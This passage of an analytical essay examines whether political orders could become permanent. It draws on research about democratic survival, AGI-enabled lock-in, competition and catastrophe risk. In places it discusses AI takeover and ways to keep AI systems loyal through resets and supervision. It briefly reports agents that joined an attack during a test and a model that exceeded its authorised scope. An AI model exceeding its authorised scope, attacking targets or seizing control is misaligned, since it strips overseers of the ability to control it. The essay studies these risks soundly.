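| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Above $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |

In the poorest countries, a democracy could be expected to last eight years and a dictatorship about 150. No democracy fell in a country with income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell.

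Przeworski and Limongi used these rates to distinguish between two explanations for why rich countries are mostly democratic. One is that development brings dictatorships down. The other is that dictatorships fall for many reasons, such as a lost war or the founder's death, and that the resulting democracy survives if the country happens to be rich. The evidence favours the second. Dictatorships became less stable as income rose towards $6,000 but more stable above that level, and no particular income predicted when one would fall. Przeworski and Limongi warn against reading too much into single cases. Taiwan grew rich and then democratised, but a dictatorship with a constant 2% chance of falling each year would have had about even odds of falling between 1961 and 1995 even without growth.

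They write that above $6,055 democracies "could expect to last forever", but their counts don't support so strong a claim. If such democracies failed at a rate of 0.4% a year, their expected life would be 250 years, and there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 736 years. There is even less evidence on rich dictatorships, with a single transition in 30 years of observation above $7,000. Their headline figure, a long-run democratic share of 96.1% for countries above $4,000, is also mislabelled. Their table yields that share for countries above $5,000, and about 93% for countries above $4,000.

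Income may not be the cause, either. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, argue that historical differences between countries made some of them both rich and democratic. When they control for lasting differences, in effect comparing each country with itself over time, they find no evidence that income creates or consolidates democracy. *Level of Development and Democracy*, an analysis of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, finds that income had only a modest effect, and that democracies survived in poor countries and faltered in moderately rich ones. If income is only a marker for something else, making a country richer will not necessarily move its rates to those in a lower row of the table.

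Przeworski and Limongi also treat successive dictatorships as one continuous spell, even where, in their own example, ayatollahs succeed a shah. Their rates therefore measure how long a country stays undemocratic, and a 150-year spell could contain a dozen coups. This matters for claims about attractors because the rates are good evidence that authoritarian rule in general persists in poor countries, but hardly any evidence that a particular tyrant could entrench himself.

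### The recent decline

The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate each country's institutions. Using these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. The number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016. The fall to 87 implies that democracies broke down at an average rate of at least about 1% a year, and the rate would be higher if any autocracies became democratic in that time. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

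Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. From this, Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion from the period 1920 to 2019, when democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down.

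The longer record is a better guide to the chance of breakdown, because the 28 cases include only declines still in progress at the end of 2025. They exclude South Korea, where the decline ended and democracy survived, as well as Russia and Türkiye, where it ended in settled autocracy. Eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so it is too early to say how their declines will end. Estimating the chance of breakdown requires following all the declines that began in a given period to their end. Counting only the unfinished ones can make the estimate too high or too low.

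Even so, the new cases weaken the claim that wealth makes democracy safe. Nord and colleagues classify Hungary as an autocracy since 2018 and Mexico since 2024, though Mexico is a borderline case. By Przeworski and Limongi's measure, Hungary's income had reached $5,650 by 1987 and Mexico's $6,463 by 1981, and both countries have grown richer since. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In the older study a coup marks the end of a democracy, but Hungary's elected government removed the checks on its power one at a time. When a country loses its democracy this way, there may be no single year in which the older method would clearly record a transition.

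The United States presents a similar problem. *Is democracy in danger?*, a 2021 draft, used historical data to estimate the chance of a democratic breakdown there and found it extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. Nord and colleagues now report that the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy, the higher of their two democratic grades, and that the measure of Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025. They still class it as a democracy, with its elections largely intact. A model with two states records no change until a country crosses the line between them, so it would give no warning in a case like this. Splitting each state into grades would help, but would require estimating more rates from the same few events.

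### Garfinkel's longer view

Forty years, or even a century, is a short period for judging what is normal for human societies. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) considers the roughly five thousand years in which states have existed. Nearly all states were dictatorships until democracy spread over the last two hundred years. Trends of that length often reverse. Greek democracy flourished for a couple of centuries and then died out, and witch-hunting took off in Europe around 1500 and had nearly vanished by the early 1700s. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, concedes that other trends last much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. He still thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not. He puts the odds at about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy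 than today.

His second argument, about causes, draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and much to fear from a revolt. A landowner has good reason to fear voters, because they can divide up his estate and he can't take it elsewhere. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. He also needs educated workers, so he gains something from the schools that voters make him pay for. Industry also brings people together in cities, where they can form crowds, and the early industrial state depends on mass armies of conscripts, who can refuse to fight.

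Full automation would undo most of this. If machines do the work, a strike threatens nobody, and if machines also do the policing, a crowd may not either. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few live on investments, which would give voters strong reason to demand radical redistribution. Owners would then have more to fear from democracy, and abolishing it would be less risky for them. Garfinkel sees the industrial age as an unusually favourable period for democracy, which can hardly develop in the conditions before or after it.

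The historical argument is weaker than its five-thousand-year span suggests. Constant rates of transition between political systems could not plausibly have kept democracy rare for 4,800 years and then spread it to about half the world's countries in 200. The rates must have changed, and the long record is mostly evidence of what they were in farming societies with weak communications and little schooling. It applies to the future only if automation brings back the relevant features of those societies. The case therefore depends mostly on the argument about causes. The comparison with other trends adds little, because nobody has drawn a fair sample of social trends and counted how many reversed, and examples such as witch-hunts come to mind partly because they ended.

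Rule by one or a few was also less universal than a list of states suggests. In the interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (Democracy Paradox, 2021), the political scientist David Stasavage uses the Huron people of North America to illustrate what he calls early democracy, in which rulers had to share decisions with at least some of those they ruled. He says it arose independently in many different societies, which suggests to him that it "occurs naturally". Garfinkel considers this work and notes that early democracy was most likely where states were small and weak.

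Early democracy was common, which is reassuring, but Stasavage's reasons for its decline are a stronger cause for concern. It died out as societies grew larger, as rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced, and as people found it harder to move away. Advanced technology could make monitoring easier and moving away harder still, including in countries whose modern democracies now look secure.

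### Would the old rates still apply?

The first difficulty is that countries are not independent trials. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* points out that forms of government have tended to spread as the states that practise them gained power. Democracies multiplied among the Greek cities when Athens rose, and oligarchies when Sparta did. Communism spread with Soviet power, and democracy spread as the West became dominant. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, the dictatorships of Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland all fell in 1989 at incomes above $4,000, after Moscow stopped supporting them. The data include only 14 transitions from dictatorship above that income, so a single change of Soviet policy probably accounts for more than a quarter of them. Counting the four as one event lowers the yearly rate of transition from 5.3% to 4.2%.

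Independence would also make the outcomes people worry about, such as a wholly authoritarian world, almost impossible. If 180 countries were each authoritarian a third of the time, regardless of what the others did, about 60 would be authoritarian at any moment, and the chance that all 180 were authoritarian at once would be about one in 10⁸⁶. A wholly authoritarian world therefore requires strong links between countries, and rates for single countries don't show how strong those links would be under new technology.

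There has never been a world government. Every dictatorship so far has had foreigners who could invade it, trade with it, shelter its exiles or show its subjects a different way to live. Argentina's military government fell after losing the Falklands War. A world regime couldn't lose a foreign war, which is a reason to expect it to last longer. But it would also have no foreign enemy to blame for shortages and no ally to send troops, and it would be too large to govern without many deputies. We can't infer how these effects would balance out from the survival of dictatorships that had neighbours.

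The rates also depend on technology, so the explanation for a rate matters as much as its size. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that democracy survives in rich countries because there is less to gain by overthrowing it. A party that loses an election still gets a share of the national income, whereas a party that fights and wins gets everything. But an extra thousand dollars means less to people who already have plenty, and a rich country takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys. On this account, automation would protect democracy if it made everyone rich, but would endanger it if machines could rebuild a ruined economy in a year, because the damage from fighting would not last as long.

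In Garfinkel's account, by contrast, democracy depends on the usefulness of ordinary people as workers and soldiers, so automation would threaten it even if everyone were rich. Both accounts fit a world in which the rich countries are mostly democracies, because income and the need for ordinary people have tended to rise together, since industrial countries needed both skilled workers and large armies. The oil states might help to distinguish the two causes. Their high incomes depend little on their citizens' labour, and they are mostly autocracies, which supports Garfinkel's account. Przeworski and Limongi excluded six countries that earned at least half their income from oil. Oil states differ from other countries in many other ways, but they are among the closest existing examples of an economy that doesn't need most of its people.

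### What would count as evidence

If societies return to authoritarian rule after a disturbance, and reach it from many different starting points, that is useful evidence that it is an attractor. A regime's long survival is weaker evidence, because some regimes last for decades by luck.

| What to examine | Evidence for an attractor | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The years after a failed coup, a lost war or a ruler's death | The country soon returns to authoritarian rule | The country stays wherever the shock left it |
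| The origins of authoritarian regimes | They grow out of rich and poor countries, monarchies and democracies | They come from one kind of country, or a foreign power installs them |
| The age of regimes | The chance of falling declines as a regime gets older | It stays flat, or declines only because fragile regimes fall first |
| The loss of foreign support | The regime survives | The regime falls, as in Eastern Europe in 1989 |
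| The arrival of a new technology of control | Regimes that adopt it fall less often than similar ones that don't | Both groups fall equally often |

The same tests apply to the open order. South Korea's president tried and failed to impose martial law in 2024, and Nord and colleagues report that the country defended its democracy the following year. A dozen such recoveries from a disturbance would be better evidence that the open order is an attractor than a century of undisturbed elections in Switzerland.

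The last row of the table matters most for AI, and part of it could be tested fairly soon. Suppose that 30 dictatorships adopt automated surveillance and none falls for five years. If each still had a 2% chance of falling every year, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so it would strongly suggest that the rate had dropped. Equally strong evidence that the rate had dropped as far as 0.05% would require the same 30 regimes to last about 200 years without a single fall.

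Nobody can wait to see whether a tyranny is nearly permanent, so the case that one could be has to rest mainly on the mechanisms that would sustain it. One can count the soldiers, police and officials a government needs to stay in power and see whether the number is falling. One can also check whether a ruler's death still sets off a succession struggle, and whether the people who maintain the surveillance machines could turn them off.

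## Could technology make a social order permanent?

Every government so far has relied on people who grow old, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could end this reliance and let people build an institution that pursues almost any goal they choose for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument is about what is feasible, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would build such an institution.

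They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they don't assume superintelligence. They also don't claim that lasting institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because developing stable enough systems might take longer. For the longest institutional lifespans, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself.

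### Storing a goal without decay

The founders first have to record what they want. A written constitution records too little to settle cases they didn't foresee, just as the Bible doesn't record what its writers would have thought about technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind instead. This could be a digital copy of a person's brain, or an AGI that has spent a long time going through hard cases with the founders. When a dispute arises, the institution runs the stored mind and asks it.

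Digital storage can make copying errors extremely rare. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it loses a bit only when two of its copies flip between the same two checks. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and with five copies the chance of losing a bit is about one in 10¹⁷. The same method works for computation, where the institution runs each part several times and passes on the most common answer. A calculation of w steps then takes work proportional to w log w, which is manageable even for a very long calculation.

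The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a fire in a data centre would destroy all the copies there. The copies therefore have to be spread around the world, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, human civilisation would survive natural disasters for a million years on average. An AI-run civilisation could last longer, since asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking out the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

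### Keeping the machines loyal

The institution also needs AI systems that act on the stored goal. Nobody has yet solved the *alignment problem*, which is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would face an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough. The institution could also ban rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. The founders might accept an imperfect match with their values, because the alternative is to hand power to later generations, who may share those values even less. If nobody solves the problem before AGI is in wide use, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure at this step would probably not preserve the present order.

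An AI system that starts out loyal to an institution might not stay loyal. Error correction protects stored data, but it can't stop a mind from changing its views when it correctly understands something new. An AI system that administers a country has to keep learning, and its values may shift as it learns. To limit this, the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones.

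A majority vote among copies removes random drift but helps much less against systematic drift. The copies share a design, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from any troublesome argument, and at the extreme could halt philosophy and technology altogether. This would probably work for a long time, but a civilisation that stops inventing too early can't leave the Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

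Drift is also hard to define. Suppose the founders stored the goal that people should decide things democratically, and that centuries later digital people can copy themselves a million times before an election. One copy of the stored mind concludes that every duplicate gets a vote, and another that only the original people do. The copies disagree even though neither has malfunctioned. The institution can adopt a rule for settling such disagreements, but the founders might not recognise the democracy that results.

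Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and protection from outside disruption, but less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless aliens interfere.

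### What ended earlier regimes

No state has lasted more than a small fraction of a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main causes of past instability might not operate in the future, and they discuss four of these causes.

| Cause of instability | Past example | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost a war | A world government has no foreign rivals |
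| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed their parties' ideology | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems that don't age take over the work of government |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | People have invented everything important, or one coalition is so far ahead that no invention can help its rivals |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand aside and let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials |

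The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be right, because a new leader may change the ideology while the regime survives, and a dictator who never grows old can still lose a war or fall to a coup.

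The same reasoning applies to all four causes together. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of ending a regime, and everything else combined has a 0.01% chance. The regime then lasts about 25 years on average. Removing three of the four causes extends this to 99 years, and removing the fourth extends it to 10,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing the last one. After that, the regime's lifespan depends entirely on causes that aren't on the list, and Finnveden and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive.

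To prevent rebellion, the institution might have an AI system watch every person all the time. In 2022, computing hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, renting this hardware for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one more decade at those rates, watching everyone would cost between 100% and about 2% of world output.

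Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely. It might only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. They also note that an institution that makes revolution impossible could still let people change things by voting.

### From ten years of power to permanent power

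William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) extends the argument beyond AI-run institutions. He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise, with effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse.

Some technologies would give people more control over what comes after them. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could design his subjects wouldn't need to spy on them, because he could make sure they never wanted to rebel. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If people design new minds to share the morals of the day, society loses generational turnover, which may be one of the main ways morals improve. People might even edit their own minds, as a religious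 zealot might do to make his faith unshakeable.

Other developments would leave fewer ways to upset a plan. Once people had invented everything important, no new technology would disrupt society, and a global hegemon would have no serious rivals. Several powers could also last side by side if defence became much easier than attack. Past periods of strong defence, such as the age of castles, ended when better weapons arrived. But Forethought suggests that defenders of star systems might keep their advantage, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could put clouds of dust in their way or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted to take.

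A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can expect to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. A regime could therefore pass the point of no return well before anyone has the means to make it permanent, and MacAskill thinks this may already be possible.

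The leaders can rule permanently only if their risk of losing power keeps shrinking quickly from one stage to the next. If they have a 90% chance of surviving each stage, they have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which last 10,230 years in total, but they are certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that they never fail is about 81%. An early success at holding on to power is therefore only weak evidence that a regime has reached escape velocity.

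MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the odds to about 79–21 either way. It would also fall by a third, on average, if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. MacAskill's estimate fits either case, and he presents it as his own judgement, without a calculation. Forethought's researchers similarly judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

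### Which order would last?

None of these mechanisms favours a particular kind of order, so they could preserve a democracy as well as a tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues' examples of goals that an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, and whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. Which order lasts would depend on who holds power when the technology arrives and what they want.

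The founders of an open order have more to specify than a dictator does, and more ways to get it wrong. A dictator can tell his machines to obey him and stop there. The founders want their order to resist coups but allow elections and changes of mind, so they have to decide whether voters may vote to end voting. If they allow it, the order isn't locked in, and if they forbid it, they overrule every later generation on that question. This difficulty isn't fatal, since Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy.

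An open society that leaves everything undecided has a different problem. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, it becomes more likely than not within about 700 years. People could avoid this only by making the yearly chance fall towards zero, which would require locking in at least a rule against lock-in.

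### Would competition undo it?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of this argument from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Cities and firms can outlive all their members, yet what they value often changes greatly. Software also deteriorates, even though it doesn't age biologically. Immortal beings could also go on competing with one another for ever. Lock-in therefore needs a takeover, and the only route Hanson considers remotely adequate is a single AI system suddenly outgrowing all of humanity, which he is sceptical will happen.

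Finnveden and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that an institution's values would drift. A city's values change because new people keep replacing the old ones, but the institution they describe could restore earlier versions of its AI systems from backups. This reply works best for a ruler without rivals, who would lose little by doing so. A government that resets its AI systems every month, while its rivals' systems go on learning, may fall behind and lose a war. Whether values could be kept stable therefore depends a good deal on whether competition would end.

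Karnofsky thinks technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor, but he is much less sure that it could end military competition. That competition might end if one side got far enough ahead in AI, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and bound themselves not to attack, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Only the first would put all of civilisation under one order, while the other two would leave several orders, each of which might be permanent within its own borders.

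He suggests that a lead of a few months in AI could be worth several centuries of scientific progress. Research would have to go 1,200 times faster than it does now for three months to be worth three centuries. If it went only ten times faster, the same lead would be worth two and a half years, and rivals have often survived being that far behind. Much of the disagreement with Hanson is about how much faster research would go.

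Even endless competition might have a predictable result. Karnofsky thinks the most productive and aggressive digital beings could fill most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. Hanson also treats the evolution of the fittest values as a separate process from a takeover. This evolution is closer to an attractor in the mathematical sense, because societies could reach the same result from many different starting points without anyone choosing it. Karnofsky's remaining possibility is a world that stays unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about all this.

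MacAskill's book recommends that humanity limit competition for a while and reflect before settling anything. Hanson also doubts this remedy, because a central power strong enough to limit competition might make its own values permanent.

### Do effects other than extinction wash out?

The washing-out hypothesis is that the effects of our actions fade over time. Some longtermists accept it for everything except extinction, and conclude that anyone who cares about the far future should concentrate on survival.

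MacAskill first questions whether extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. With even odds on both, there is only a one-in-four chance that it stays empty. Someone who can't predict whether one civilisation would be better than another should therefore think that preventing extinction does about 75% less good than it first appears. That person also has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own.

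A consistent sceptic could accept both conclusions, so MacAskill also answers the objection directly. He argues that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. The comparison gives his argument limited support, because we know that friction will stop the ball but disagree about whether anything similar will slow history. A stronger argument is that technology could remove particular causes of change, such as death and foreign war.

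Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts the objection into numbers. Suppose that someone's action puts the world into a state it would otherwise not be in. He assumes that events which cancel this difference occur at a constant rate of r per year. Such an event either takes the world out of the state or would have brought it there anyway. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is

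e^(−rt)

and on average it lasts 1/r years. If r is one in 100,000, the average is 100,000 years. The difference has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100,000, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. For even odds of lasting a million years, r would have to be about 0.0000007 or lower.

The figure 1/r is the duration of the difference a person makes, which can be much shorter than the duration of the state itself. For example, if a tyranny lasts a million years but the same tyranny would otherwise have arisen a century later, whoever set it up early has changed only that century.

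Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health with spending it on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. The public health spending would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, and he cautiously assumes that the other spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by two in a hundred trillion. If humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, reducing the risk does about 0.000000012/r times as much good as public health, which is about a thousandth as much when r is one in 100,000. If humanity starts to settle other stars in about a thousand years, reducing the risk does about 33,000 times as much good with the same r. The value of a lasting difference therefore depends heavily on how large civilisation becomes while that difference lasts.

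Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail to. This supports the view that extinction is special. But his suspicion is an intuition, given without an estimate, and it applies to a world in which people can still change their institutions. If the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe worked, they would lower r for institutions too, perhaps to the level for extinction.

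We don't know r, and this uncertainty can greatly increase the expected lifespan. Suppose there is a 50% chance that r is one in a hundred, because lock-in fails, and a 50% chance that it is one in a million, because lock-in works. The expected lifespan is half of 100 years plus half of a million, or about 500,000 years. Averaging the two rates instead gives about one in 200, which wrongly suggests a lifespan of 200 years. Even so, there is a 50% chance that the difference will be gone within about 720 years. That figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what will probably happen, while someone who cares about the average will take lock-in very seriously even if it probably fails.

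### How close are current systems?

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every task a person can, and AI systems in late 2026 can't. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tests can measure reliably. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the research priorities.

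Current AI systems do not follow instructions as reliably as lock-in would require. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An institution meant to last a million years would need systems that stay within their instructions throughout, or supervisors that catch them whenever they don't.

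Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely and use different definitions. MacAskill cites a 77% chance by 2045 from the forecasting site Metaculus. A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition, and the median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Even 2050 is within the lifetimes of many people now in power. If AI systems become that capable before anyone can make them reliably loyal, the more likely danger is permanent rule by machines whose goals nobody chose.

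## Does preventing catastrophe lead to total control?

People who fear catastrophe have a reason to accept a power that nobody can resist. If a few individuals could one day kill billions, someone would have to stop them, and whoever is strong enough to do that may also be too strong to remove. The strength of this argument depends on the catastrophe, because extinction, social collapse and loss of control to AI systems would last for very different lengths of time.

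### Which catastrophes last?

Extinction is an absorbing state, but collapse is permanent only if too few people survive it or if the survivors never rebuild.

Luisa Rodriguez has estimated, for three cases, how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She defines a collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and effective government, failing together for more than six months.

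| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a temporary but more severe change of climate | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

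Leftover food and supplies would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish, and the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers already grow their own food. The Franklin Expedition is some evidence that supplies may not be enough, since it lost over 100 well-equipped men in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

Rodriguez also relies on survivors being scattered. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each still with a 99% chance of dying out, it is 45%. The calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. If there were a 5% chance of another disaster that kills every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that links between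 the groups' fates would raise the risk, but she finds it extremely difficult to think of a catastrophe that would affect the whole world equally.

Surviving is easier than recovering, and her estimates leave out the possibility that survivors stagnate for ever. Past collapses give some grounds for hope. In *The rewards of ruin*, Luke Kemp points out that a famous ancient poem mourns the destruction of Akkad, yet people went on living in the city and new kings later ruled it. He argues that collapse often had upsides for most people. But according to the publisher's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a future collapse will probably be global, swift and irreversible, because modern systems are so fast, complex and interconnected.

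These two views are compatible. When an ancient state fell, its neighbours still had seed, tools and scribes. After a global collapse there would be no such neighbours, though survivors would inherit libraries and a great deal of refined metal. Nobody has seen a global collapse, so we have no record for estimating how long recovery would take.

Even if people usually recover from a collapse, repeated collapses can lead to extinction. Suppose civilisation collapses after 1,000 years on average, takes 500 years to rebuild, and dies out in 1% of collapses. It would spend about a third of its time rebuilding and last about 150,000 years on average before extinction.

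Loss of control to AI systems could last as long as extinction, even if people survived. The backups and error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe would preserve a goal that no human chose just as well as one that the founders wanted. But an AI takeover is stable only if the machines can run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep them going, and no rival can displace them. If they took over before they could do this work, they would depend on human workers, who could refuse to help. Rival AI systems might also fight one another.

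These differences affect how much control is worth accepting. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Concern for future generations is also a reason to avoid permanent tyranny. A person could reasonably accept lasting surveillance to prevent extinction but refuse it to prevent a collapse that ends after two centuries.

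### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

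He illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would also find the method. Eventually somebody would use such a bomb, out of ideology, greed, revenge or curiosity.

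Bostrom calls the present world order the *semi-anarchic default condition*. It has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

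The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

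"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets its threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chooses this level because even critics of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. That is plausible if people can withdraw the surveillance later. If they can't, they may be accepting a permanent loss to prevent a temporary one, and the hypothesis alone doesn't settle whether they should.

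Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | The danger | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
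| 2b | Many people each do slight damage, and it adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and normal caution doesn't reveal it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Surveillance of everyone matters most for Type 1 dangers. When states are the danger, Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. When many small polluters are the danger, a state can punish them afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom allows that some other Type 2b dangers, such as an invention that made criminal enterprises much easier to expand, might also call for unprecedented surveillance. Type 1 could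 require global governance too, because if one attack could kill billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would put everyone at risk. The remedy would then be close surveillance in every country and an authority able to impose it on unwilling governments.

### Why ordinary policing would not be enough

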